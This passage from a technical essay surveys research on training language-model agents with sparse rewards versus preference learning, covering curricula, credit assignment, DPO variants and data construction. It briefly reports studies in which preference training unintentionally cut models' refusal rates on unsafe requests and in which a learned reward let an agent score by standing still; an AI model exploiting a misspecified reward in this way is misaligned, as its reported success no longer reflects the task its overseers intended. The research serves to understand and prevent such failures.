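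Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several proposed remedies on a search puzzle. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given end point. With ten branches of ten nodes each, their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded. They tried four training methods:

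- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step by letting the model finish the task several times from before and after it.
- Rewarding Progress, which does something similar but lets a second model, the prover, finish the task.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which encourages varied attempts so that at least one may succeed.

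All four methods stayed at zero on the large graph. On a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%, all four solved the task. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO there, so its finer credit assignment helped. On the large graph, every continuation failed both before and after each step, so VinePPO had no difference in success rate from which to assign credit.

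The failure of Rewarding Progress is more surprising. Prakash and Buvanesh gave it provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs, and these produced a non-zero signal for about half of the steps or more. The trained model still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model they were meant to guide. Frequent feedback based on a more capable model is therefore not always enough. (They wrote their own code for several of the methods, so the original versions might have done better.)

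Adding easier graphs to the training data did work, with no change to the Dr. GRPO algorithm:

| Graphs in the training data | Result on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes |
|---|---|
| Ten branches of ten nodes only | No success |
| Also two branches of five nodes | No success |
| Also five branches of two nodes | No success |
| Also five branches of five nodes | Learned to solve them |
| All of these together | Learned to solve them |

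The easier tasks had to require the right skill. When trained on graphs with only two branches, the model learned to try two and then give an answer. When the branches had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never needed to backtrack. A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the large graphs, so much of the skill carried over. For a cooking agent, the equivalent would be to begin with one-ingredient recipes, as Yin and May did. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing all available difficulties when nobody knows which easy tasks will transfer, but the model must still be able to solve some of the easy ones.

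Intermediate rewards can also get training started. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs for Manufactoria, a puzzle game they had converted into a new programming language. On one family of puzzles, the starting model didn't produce a single fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training it using GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise didn't improve it. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

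Sun and colleagues first trained the model on the share of tests passed, then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles. The strict reward was therefore usable once the partial reward had made full solutions slightly less rare. This remedy requires a measure of partial success that rises as the model gets closer to a full solution, such as test cases passed for programs or recipe steps completed for cooking games.

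Success may still be possible when the starting rate in such experiments is zero. After 128 failures in a row, the true success rate on a puzzle could be as high as about 2%. Whether learning starts then depends partly on how many attempts the training run allows.

### Hints and demonstrations

When a problem has a reference solution, training can reveal part of it. If the agent in the ten-command game receives the first three of the six correct commands, its chance of winning by random play rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) begins with a round of training without hints. If all attempts at a problem fail, the model sees the first part of the solution in the next round. It gets no hints for problems it has already solved. The model also keeps attempting every problem without help, and most of the training comes from these attempts.

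*Scaf-GRPO* (2025) also gives hints only for problems that the model can't solve, but puts them in the prompt as advice. The model still writes the whole answer, so the training data come from its own policy. In both methods, the reward is still computed online, but the information that makes success possible comes from someone who already knows the answer.

One can also show the model a full solution when all its own attempts fail, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *SuperRL*. If at least one attempt in a group earns a reward, the model learns from rewards as usual. Otherwise, it imitates an expert's solution to that problem. They trained models on five sets of maths problems and tested each model on seven. SuperRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 24 of the 35 comparisons, lost in 10 and tied in one.

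SuperRL did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in some cases where it should have been most useful. After training on LIMO, a set of 817 problems selected for their difficulty, SuperRL solved 37.0% of the LIMO test problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning solved 44.1%. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, SuperRL reached 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6% for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can replace a missing reward signal, but the results depend on the data and on when the model sees the demonstrations.

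### How many successes are enough

The usual reply to the first premise is that sparse rewards work well once the starting model succeeds occasionally. Singh and colleagues' PPO agent supports this. It won 4% of its training quests at the start, and at that rate about half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one win.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, investigated how many successes GRPO needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, which let them control exactly what each model had seen. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. If the key has failed twice, the hammer is usually the better choice. They varied how often the models had seen a player switch at this point, from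 once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with a reward for escaping from the room.

When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the early games, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training made the switch less likely, because the key still earned most of the rewards. Training on sparse rewards can thus suppress a better action when a familiar one is rewarded often enough.

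In the less extreme cases, almost every run learned to switch either for all nine types of obstacle or for none. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could use the starting model to predict a run's odds of learning to switch. They calculated how many groups would contain at least one win with the new tool over the whole run. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch, compared with half of the runs at 35 groups and nine in ten at 80.

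If the same threshold held for the ten-command game, a 50% chance of learning would take about 700 games at a starting success rate of 10%, 35,000 at 0.1% and 35 million with random play. The threshold won't carry over exactly, because it comes from one kind of puzzle and models with at most 85 million parameters, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. But the calculation shows why a success rate of 0.1% can be workable in a fast simulator and impractical when each attempt takes an hour.

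As predicted, a larger budget helped. When the researchers allowed four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the success rate from 1 in 10 runs to 10 in 10. Splitting a fixed budget into eight fresh starts lowered it from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, because every restart discarded the earlier progress. Near the threshold, one run can succeed completely while another with the same settings fails completely, so a single failed run is weak evidence against reward maximisation.

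### Working out which action earned the reward

Even when an agent wins regularly, GRPO needs many games to separate useful commands from useless ones, because it gives every command in a run the same advantage. Suppose reading the cookbook raises the chance of winning from 10% to 20%. It takes about 100 games with this command and 100 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. If a command raises the chance only from 10% to 11%, it takes about 7,500 of each. Long tasks contain many steps with small effects like this, so credit assignment can require a lot of data.

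The size of the updates adds a further distortion. Wang and colleagues show that for a single choice with probabilities $\pi(a)$, the average squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's scores is

$$1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2.$$

When a model chooses among ten equally likely commands, the expected squared norm of the gradient of the chosen command's log-probability with respect to the logits is 0.9. If the model gives one command a probability of 95% and the others share the rest equally, it is only about 0.1. A successful run therefore tends to change the model most where it was unsure, whether or not those steps mattered. Wang and colleagues propose enlarging the updates for confident steps, shrinking them for uncertain ones, and adding a bonus for actions that lead to situations where the model is less uncertain. They report better results than GRPO on three agent tasks. But confidence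 is only an indirect sign of which steps helped, since an agent can be very confident about a useless step, such as opening an empty fridge.

VinePPO measures the value of a step more directly, by comparing how often the model finishes the task when it starts from just before the step and from just after it. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, the extra attempts made each training iteration about five times slower, which offsets some of the time saved by needing fewer iterations. VinePPO also requires an environment that can restart from the middle of a task, which is easy for a graph puzzle or a text game but often impossible for a robot or an agent working on a live website.

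## What a preference tells a learner that a reward does not

The second premise of the Stanford claim is that an agent learns more from preferences between actions than from a sparse reward. The students' own results gave little support for this, since DPO alone won 6% of the test games and plain imitation won 37%. Three serious arguments still support the premise: a judge can compare actions at every step, people can compare behaviour even when nobody can write a reward for it, and comparisons may be more reliable than scores.

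### A label at every step

In a task of 20 steps with a reward only at the end, one run gives the learner one reward. If a judge compares two possible actions at each step, the learner gets 20 labels from the same run. Each label also refers to a particular action, so the learner has less need to work out which steps mattered.

This advantage grows as success becomes rarer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A win-or-lose reward carries one bit if the agent wins half its games, but only about 0.01 bits on average if it wins one in a thousand, because the reward is nearly always zero and therefore predictable. A comparison can carry up to one bit however rarely the agent wins.

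But this argument supports any frequent feedback, including a reward at every step or a demonstration. With ten commands to choose from, a demonstration of the right one rules out the other nine, while a comparison rules out only one. This may partly explain why SFT did so much better than DPO in the Stanford study, where both learned from the same solver.

Preferences between whole runs aren't dense at all, because one label covers two runs. They also leave the credit assignment problem in place. The log-ratio of a run is the sum of the log-ratios of its commands,

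$$\Delta_w = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

so the DPO loss gives every command in the winning run the same positive coefficient and every command in the losing run the same negative one. GRPO treats the commands in a run in much the same way. There is a useful exception, however. If both runs begin with the same commands and the same responses from the game, those terms cancel in $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, and the loss acts only on what happened after the runs parted. Suppose two agents read the cookbook and take the pepper, and then one fries it and the other eats it raw. This pair locates the mistake much better than two unrelated runs would.

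### How much behaviour to compare

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared preferences of different lengths on three tasks for language-model agents: household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). Each task gives one reward at the end. GPT-4o supplied expert runs, and the researchers kept only those with a high final reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on these runs with SFT, then ran the resulting agents once to produce worse behaviour for the preference pairs. The dataset stayed fixed after that.

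A trajectory-level pair compares a whole expert run with a whole agent run that earned a lower reward. A step-level pair compares the rest of an expert run from some point onward with the agent's own attempt to finish from that point. Gao and colleagues add an intermediate level, the action group, which is a short sequence of actions such as going to the sink and washing an apple. The agent starts from the same point as the expert and produces a group of the same length. A group's score is the average final reward when the agent finishes the task five times from the point where the group ends.

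Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), adds together an imitation loss and DPO losses at all three levels. It also uses a curriculum. Training starts with short groups in which the expert clearly did better, then brings in longer groups and closer comparisons. These are the averages of six scores across the three tasks:

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
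|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 29.6 |
| SFT on expert runs | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| SFT, also on the agent's own successful runs | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Trajectory-level preferences after SFT | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Step-level preferences after SFT | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL after SFT | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, as in the Stanford study, but preferences then added a clear gain of 3 to 7 points, which they did not in that study. Step-level preferences did no better than trajectory-level ones, although by the density argument they should have done much better. Collecting the step-level data for ALFWorld took about 750,000 model calls, compared with 30,000 for the trajectory-level data. With the smaller model, the two methods solved 66.7% and 66.4% of the chores in unfamiliar rooms.

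One explanation is that the 20 labels from a 20-step run overlap heavily. A step-level pair compares everything from its step to the end of the run, so neighbouring pairs contain almost the same expert behaviour. If the agent's first command was fine and its mistake came six steps later, the loss still makes the first command less likely. Estimates from a few rollouts are also noisy. With five attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. Gao and colleagues add that some actions are useful only in combination, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple.

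HPL's ablations support comparing groups, with some reservations. Removing the group-level loss lowered scores more on every task than removing either of the other losses. But the curriculum also contributed a lot. Without it, the larger model's score fell from 67.8 to 65.3, more than half of HPL's lead over step-level preferences, and the smaller model's fell from 58.7 to 57.6, about a third of the lead. The method of dividing runs into groups also mattered. Groups that GPT-4o marked out by meaning had the highest average on both models, beating the weakest method by 2.7 points on the smaller model and 2.1 on the larger. Groups that began wherever the agent was unsure did almost as well on the larger model, but scored 2.5 points less on the smaller one.

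Gao and colleagues also prove that group comparisons greatly reduce variance while adding a small bias. The proof doesn't explain these results, because it relies on discounting to make whatever happens after a group unimportant, and these tasks give a reward only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.3 used in training, keeping the proof's bound on the bias below 0.1 requires groups of 637 steps, but an ALFWorld run has at most 30.

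### Tasks for which nobody can write a reward

The argument from expressibility is older than DPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained an agent on a reward model fitted to people's choices between its trajectories. The training was online because the agent kept producing new trajectories for people to compare.

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) was designed to encourage such methods with four tasks in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world of blocks. Agents had to find a cave, build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up animals in a village, and build a house in the style of the village. The organisers expected that rewards for these tasks would be hard to write, so they supplied only a description in English and human demonstrations. People judged the finished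 agents by comparing them in pairs.

The competition didn't require entrants to learn from preferences. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams of the first year used very different methods and did about equally well. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the second year's results in more detail. Teams could start from a model that already knew how to move around Minecraft, and had more than 600 hours of demonstrations. The scores below come from the judges' comparisons, through a rating system similar to those used for chess players:

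| Entrant | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written scripts, image recognition and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying the expert's actions from the most similar situation | 0.13 |
| voggite | Imitation with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward model fitted to human preferences | −0.36 |
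| KABasalt | Imitation and a reward model fitted to human preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | – | −1.35 |

The judges could easily express what they wanted through comparisons, without anyone defining a beautiful waterfall. They ranked both people far above every agent and put the random agent last. Preferences did less well as a training signal, and the two teams that used them finished just below plain imitation. This is weak evidence against the method, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics card, and KABasalt struggled to make its software components work together. But the results do show that a task without a written reward doesn't have to be learned from preferences. Demonstrations also convey what people want, and GoUp's engineers wrote much of the solution themselves.

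*BEDD* (2023), a later dataset built around the same tasks, similarly describes BASALT as unusual because an agent can learn what the task is only from human feedback or data. One advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that someone who can't build a good house can still recognise one.

Preferences had more success with chatbots. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that no objective scale exists for the quality of a chatbot's reply, and say that preference-based methods were crucial in training InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

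A sparse-reward task is a different case, because it has a reward by definition. The cooking game can detect whether the agent ate the meal, but a measure of partial progress may be hard to write. A person can see that an agent holding the right pepper is doing better than one wandering around the garden, even if neither finishes. The person's comparison then gives the learner information about progress that the final reward lacks, but only because the person understands the task.

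### Comparisons and ratings

People find it hard to score things consistently, which makes their scores noisy. One judge's 7 may be another's 5, and the same judge may give a different score next week. Asking judges to choose the better of two options could avoid much of this noise. Ji, Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which people made such choices fairly accurately, and they calculate how much the difference between scoring and choosing could matter to a learner.

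Their setting is much simpler than a game. The learner has a fixed dataset and makes a single decision in each situation, choosing from a short list of actions. A judge's rating is $h(r, \varepsilon)$, where $r$ is the true reward, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $h$ can distort the scale as long as better actions still get higher ratings on average. In their main example, the average rating is $r^2$. True rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and noise hides it more easily. But they assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true, undistorted rewards.

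Under these assumptions, learning from preferences is clearly better than learning from ratings. When every action is equally common in the data, the error from ratings shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of samples, while the error from preferences shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. If the data cover little more than the best actions, a standard cautious algorithm, which selects actions that score well even on a pessimistic estimate, may never find the right policy from ratings, even with unlimited data. It fails because it is given a limit on the size of the noise but not the noise's shape.

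The advantage disappears once the comparisons contain the same distortion. For a single choice between two actions, Ji, Wang and colleagues show that

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2,$$

where $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons that the learner needs, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the rating noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is already severe, yet the learner needs fewer than a sixteenth as many ratings as comparisons. This result is less damaging to preferences than it looks. On that scale the gap between two actions is at most 1, and the Bradley–Terry model then has judges choose the better action at most 73% of the time. Real judges may do better when one option is obviously good and the other obviously bad.

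The theory shows what follows if comparisons are more reliable, but it doesn't establish that they are. Ji, Wang and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference methods that human comparisons probably contain less bias. Comparisons also have their own failures. Milani and colleagues found that judges in the second BASALT competition declared a draw in 28% to 44% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 80% in the first year. The researchers also discarded 417 poor-quality answers and kept 3,049.

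The argument for replacing unreliable human ratings with preferences hardly applies to a text game or a maths problem with an automatic checker, because the program gives the same result the same score every time.

### When the reward supplies the preference

Suppose a program marks run A as better than run B whenever A earned the higher final reward. This label records only which reward was higher, so it omits the rewards' actual values and adds no information to them. If training on preferences works better than training on the reward, the extra information must come from a judge who has information the reward doesn't capture, an expert who supplied one of the runs, or the choice of which behaviour to compare.

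HPL is a good example, because the only feedback from its environments is the final reward. Some of its extra information comes from GPT-4o. GPT-4o averaged only 33.2 on the same six scores, less than the small model after SFT, so much of the quality of the training data must have come from selecting its runs by final reward. More information comes from extra play. Scoring two options at each of 20 steps, with five attempts each, takes 200 attempts that each end with their own reward, so the 20 dense labels summarise 200 sparse rewards. Many of those attempts also start partway along an expert's successful run, where a win is much more likely than at the beginning.

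An online learner could use the same expert and extra attempts, but Gao and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Their results therefore show that some preference methods outperform others, but not that learning from preferences outperforms reward maximisation.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how close preferences and rewards can be. Its method, Tree-GRPO, is an online algorithm that uses neither an expert nor preference labels. For each question, the agent first makes a few complete attempts. The algorithm then picks random steps in these attempts and has the agent continue from each in a new way, so the attempts form trees with shared beginnings. Two initial attempts with two new branches each give six complete attempts for about as much computation as four. The algorithm then uses GRPO's usual calculation to compare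 each attempt with the others in its tree and, separately, with those in all the trees.

Comparing attempts that share a beginning amounts to a preference between what came after it. To make this exact, Ji, Ma and colleagues assume that a branching point has only two possible continuations. One wins and earns 1, and the other loses and earns 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the winning one, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the changes of weights that make the winning and the losing continuation more probable. The average reward is $p$, so the advantage of winning is $1-p$ and that of losing is $-p$. The agent wins with probability $p$ and loses with probability $1-p$, which makes the expected update

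$$p\,(1-p)\,g_w + (1-p)(-p)\,g_l = p\,(1-p)\,(g_w - g_l).$$

For step-level DPO on the same two continuations, with $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy left out, the update is

$$(1-p)\,(g_w - g_l).$$

Both updates point in the same direction and differ only in their weight:

| Agent's chance of winning from this point | Weight in step-level DPO | Weight in the online method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
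| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The missing factor is $p$, the chance that the agent finds the winning continuation by itself. When the agent usually wins, the two methods are nearly the same. When it almost never wins, DPO still learns at full strength because someone has put the winning continuation into its dataset. This is the benefit of a supplied solution, and it has little to do with ranking. (Tree-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which raises the online weight in the first row to about 0.03, but it still falls to zero as wins disappear.)

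The same simplification also makes DPO identical to imitation. If there are only two continuations, their probabilities add up to one, and the DPO loss reduces to $-\log p$, the SFT loss on the winner. A rejected example can add something only when there are more than two continuations, as there usually are. The equivalence therefore describes the form of the updates and can't show which method will train a better agent.

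Tree-GRPO's experiments show that rearranging the same rewards into better comparisons can help. Ji, Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that require several searches, with a reward based on the final answer. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.8% on four test sets. Adding the tree's extra attempts, but comparing them only across all trees, raised the average to 33.8%. Also comparing attempts within each tree raised it to 36.8%. More than half of that last gain came from Bamboogle, a test set of only 125 questions, and the average gain on the other three sets was just under 2 points. Using within-tree comparisons alone made training collapse because each tree contained only three attempts, but it worked when each tree had seven.

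Finer comparisons were not always better here either. When the trees branched at random tokens instead of between complete steps, the average dropped to 22.2%, well below ordinary GRPO. Tree-GRPO also added little on BrowseComp, a set of very difficult web searches where the agent rarely succeeded. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.2% before training, 2.4% after GRPO and 2.6% after Tree-GRPO. Ji, Ma and colleagues mainly blame their limited training data, but having few successes to compare would have the same effect.

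### What a comparison leaves out

A preference records which option was better but not by how much. A judge who prefers a finished meal to one finished slightly later produces the same label as a judge who prefers a finished meal to a burnt pepper. In the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can recover the size of a difference from how often judges disagree, since close calls produce mixed answers. A program that applies a fixed rule always labels the same pair the same way, so its labels lack this information.

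Leaving out how much better one run was than another can change which policy looks best. Suppose an agent can either read the recipe for cooking the pepper or guess. Reading the recipe always earns 4.0 points. Guessing earns 4.1 points, including a small bonus for speed, 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Guessing therefore wins 90% of the comparisons with reading but averages only 3.69 points. A learner trained only on which run won each comparison will favour guessing, while one that maximises reward will read the recipe.

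HPL's DPO loss does not use the size of the difference in estimated reward between the expert's group and the agent's. Its curriculum partly makes up for this by sorting the pairs by that difference. When Gao and colleagues sorted them by length alone, the average fell by about one point on both models, so the size of the difference was useful to the method.

Comparisons can also hide a failure that both options share. In BASALT, GoUp beat every other agent, so it would have been the example to follow in a dataset that contained only agents. How far it fell short of competent play became visible because Milani and colleagues had also recorded two people doing the same tasks. HPL's trajectory-level pairs include a similar reference point, since the winner is an expert run with a high final reward. Pairs of an agent's own attempts lack one. If both cooking runs end without a meal, two rewards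 of zero show that both failed, but a preference for one of them does not.

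## Building preference data that an offline learner can use

The third premise of the Stanford claim is that preferences work well when an expert or a selection process supplies them. DPO did badly even when the students' pairs came from a perfect solver, so correct labels are not enough. Whoever builds the dataset also has to decide where the candidate responses come from, which ones to pair, who judges them and which pairs to discard. A bad choice at any of these steps can make a correctly labelled dataset useless or harmful.

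### How the loss can fall while the agent gets worse

The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the winner has become relative to the loser, so training can reduce it without making the winner any more likely. Suppose a policy gives both commands in a pair a log-probability of −10, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ changes this to −12 for the winner and −30 for the loser. The log-ratios are then −2 and −20, and the implied score gap is $0.1 \times 18 = 1.8$. The loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.15, and the pair's weight in later updates drops from 0.5 to 0.14, even though the winner is now about seven times less likely than before.

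When both commands lose probability, that probability must go to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the winner, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Even with a single prompt and one-word answers, training a model to prefer one answer can make that answer less likely, and the lost probability can go to words with the opposite meaning or to variants of the same word. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to the same word with different capitalisation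 or a space in front.

This happens because a language model scores each word by multiplying its internal state by that word's vector, and DPO moves the state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose each vector is a single number for how strongly the word denies something, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the difference is $1 - 2 = -1$. A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

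For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2,$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the winner and the loser. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five levels of this score. The higher the score, the more the winners' probability fell, while pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict the damage.

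Preference pairs with similar answers backfired in a safety test by Razin and colleagues. They had two models answer unsafe requests, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one. Training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

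Keeping only the 5% of preference pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so effective filtering meant discarding at least 85% of the labelled pairs. Agent data may be especially prone to this problem because a pair that shows exactly where a run went wrong can consist of two very similar commands, such as "fry the pepper" and "roast the pepper".

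### Whether the winner has to be good

Imitating bad examples makes an agent worse, but learning from preferences between poor responses might still help, because each comparison shows a direction of improvement. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality within a pair can be enough to improve a model, even if the model already does better than both responses.

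Their simplest test counted bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on answers with fewer:

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards using three headings, while DPO taught it that more headings are better but not when to stop. The model then turned nearly every word into a heading. This confirms the hypothesis but also shows a risk, since few real qualities are worth increasing without limit.

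Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with an average score of 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. In every preference pair, the winning answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scored 57.5, and the losing answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 45.8. They chose the winners by model size alone, so nobody judged the answers. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's score to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the model's original preference data, which contained answers from much larger models and rankings by GPT-4o. Tülu still improved to 59.3 when the winners came from the 1.5B model and the losers from a 0.5B one.

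The labels were far from perfect, since GPT-4o agreed in only 80.5% of cases with the rule that the larger model wins. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave 62.9, so using a better judge did not improve the overall result here.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion: the quality of the winners matters most and that of the losers much less. If winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, they show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

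$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This formula helps reconcile the two positions. Suppose the agent at the stove has one right command and one wrong one, and chooses the right one 60% of the time. The winners come from a poor agent that is right 30% of the time, and the losers from a worse one that is right 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the odds of the right command by $(0.3/0.1)/(0.7/0.9)$, or about 3.9, so the trained agent is right 85% of the time, far more often than either agent that supplied the data. But if the losers come from the agent itself, the reference policy cancels and the optimum is $\pi_w$, so the agent's accuracy falls to 30%.

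How good the winners must be therefore depends on where the losers came from. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the first case, the odds are multiplied by $3.9^{10}$, so the optimal policy is practically certain to choose the right command. The same exponent explains why there are so many headings, since it turns a small preference in the data into a near-absolute rule unless training stops early.

The experimental results are partly consistent. Pan and colleagues report that changing the losers made little difference, while better winners consistently helped, even when the gap in quality was held constant. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off, so making the losers worse after that didn't help. But they found little benefit from winners better than the model being trained,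 which contradicts Pan and colleagues.

Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the winners came from the 72B model and the losers from a 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of winners and losers both fell, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour because even the losers were much better than Tülu's own responses. An expert's second-best action may therefore be a poor choice of loser when training a weak agent.

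They also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its skill is the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle to the perfect vector. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one leaves a vector that points partly in the right direction, whatever their absolute skill. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, m,$$

where $\alpha_w$, $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_0$ are the skills of the two teachers and the student, and $m$ measures how closely the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so most pairs of teachers work. The proof offers less comfort when errors are systematic.

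Developers of large open models have adopted the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model that had learned all it could from imitation, and more SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made it worse. Pairing the same reasoning with much poorer attempts produced a useful signal again. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run on the same dataset that converged but left the model scoring below its starting point. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among them fixed the problem. The same recipe caused no such drop in a conventional network, so the data isn't always the cause of a failed DPO run.

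### When the labels are right for the wrong reason

A learner can also predict every label correctly and still learn the wrong reward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study this problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the good runs in the dataset all go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success as well as reaching the goal does. A reward model may learn to reward calm water, and an agent can then earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

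The other three worlds changed between training and testing. In one, the agent had to fetch a key that was usually yellow in training but could be any colour in the test. Chen and colleagues fitted a reward model to preferences over a fixed set of runs, then trained an agent with PPO on the learned reward. Results depended heavily on the random seed, because the reward model learned the true goal with some seeds and the false one with others.

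Their remedy, IMPEC, chooses the run whose ranking should be most informative for the reward model, then places it in a single ordered list of the runs ranked so far. Each placement gives a comparison with every other run in the list. In the world with lava to avoid, the average return over five seeds rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. The gains were small in two of the six worlds, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC may also be sensitive to labelling errors, since one misplaced run produces many wrong comparisons.

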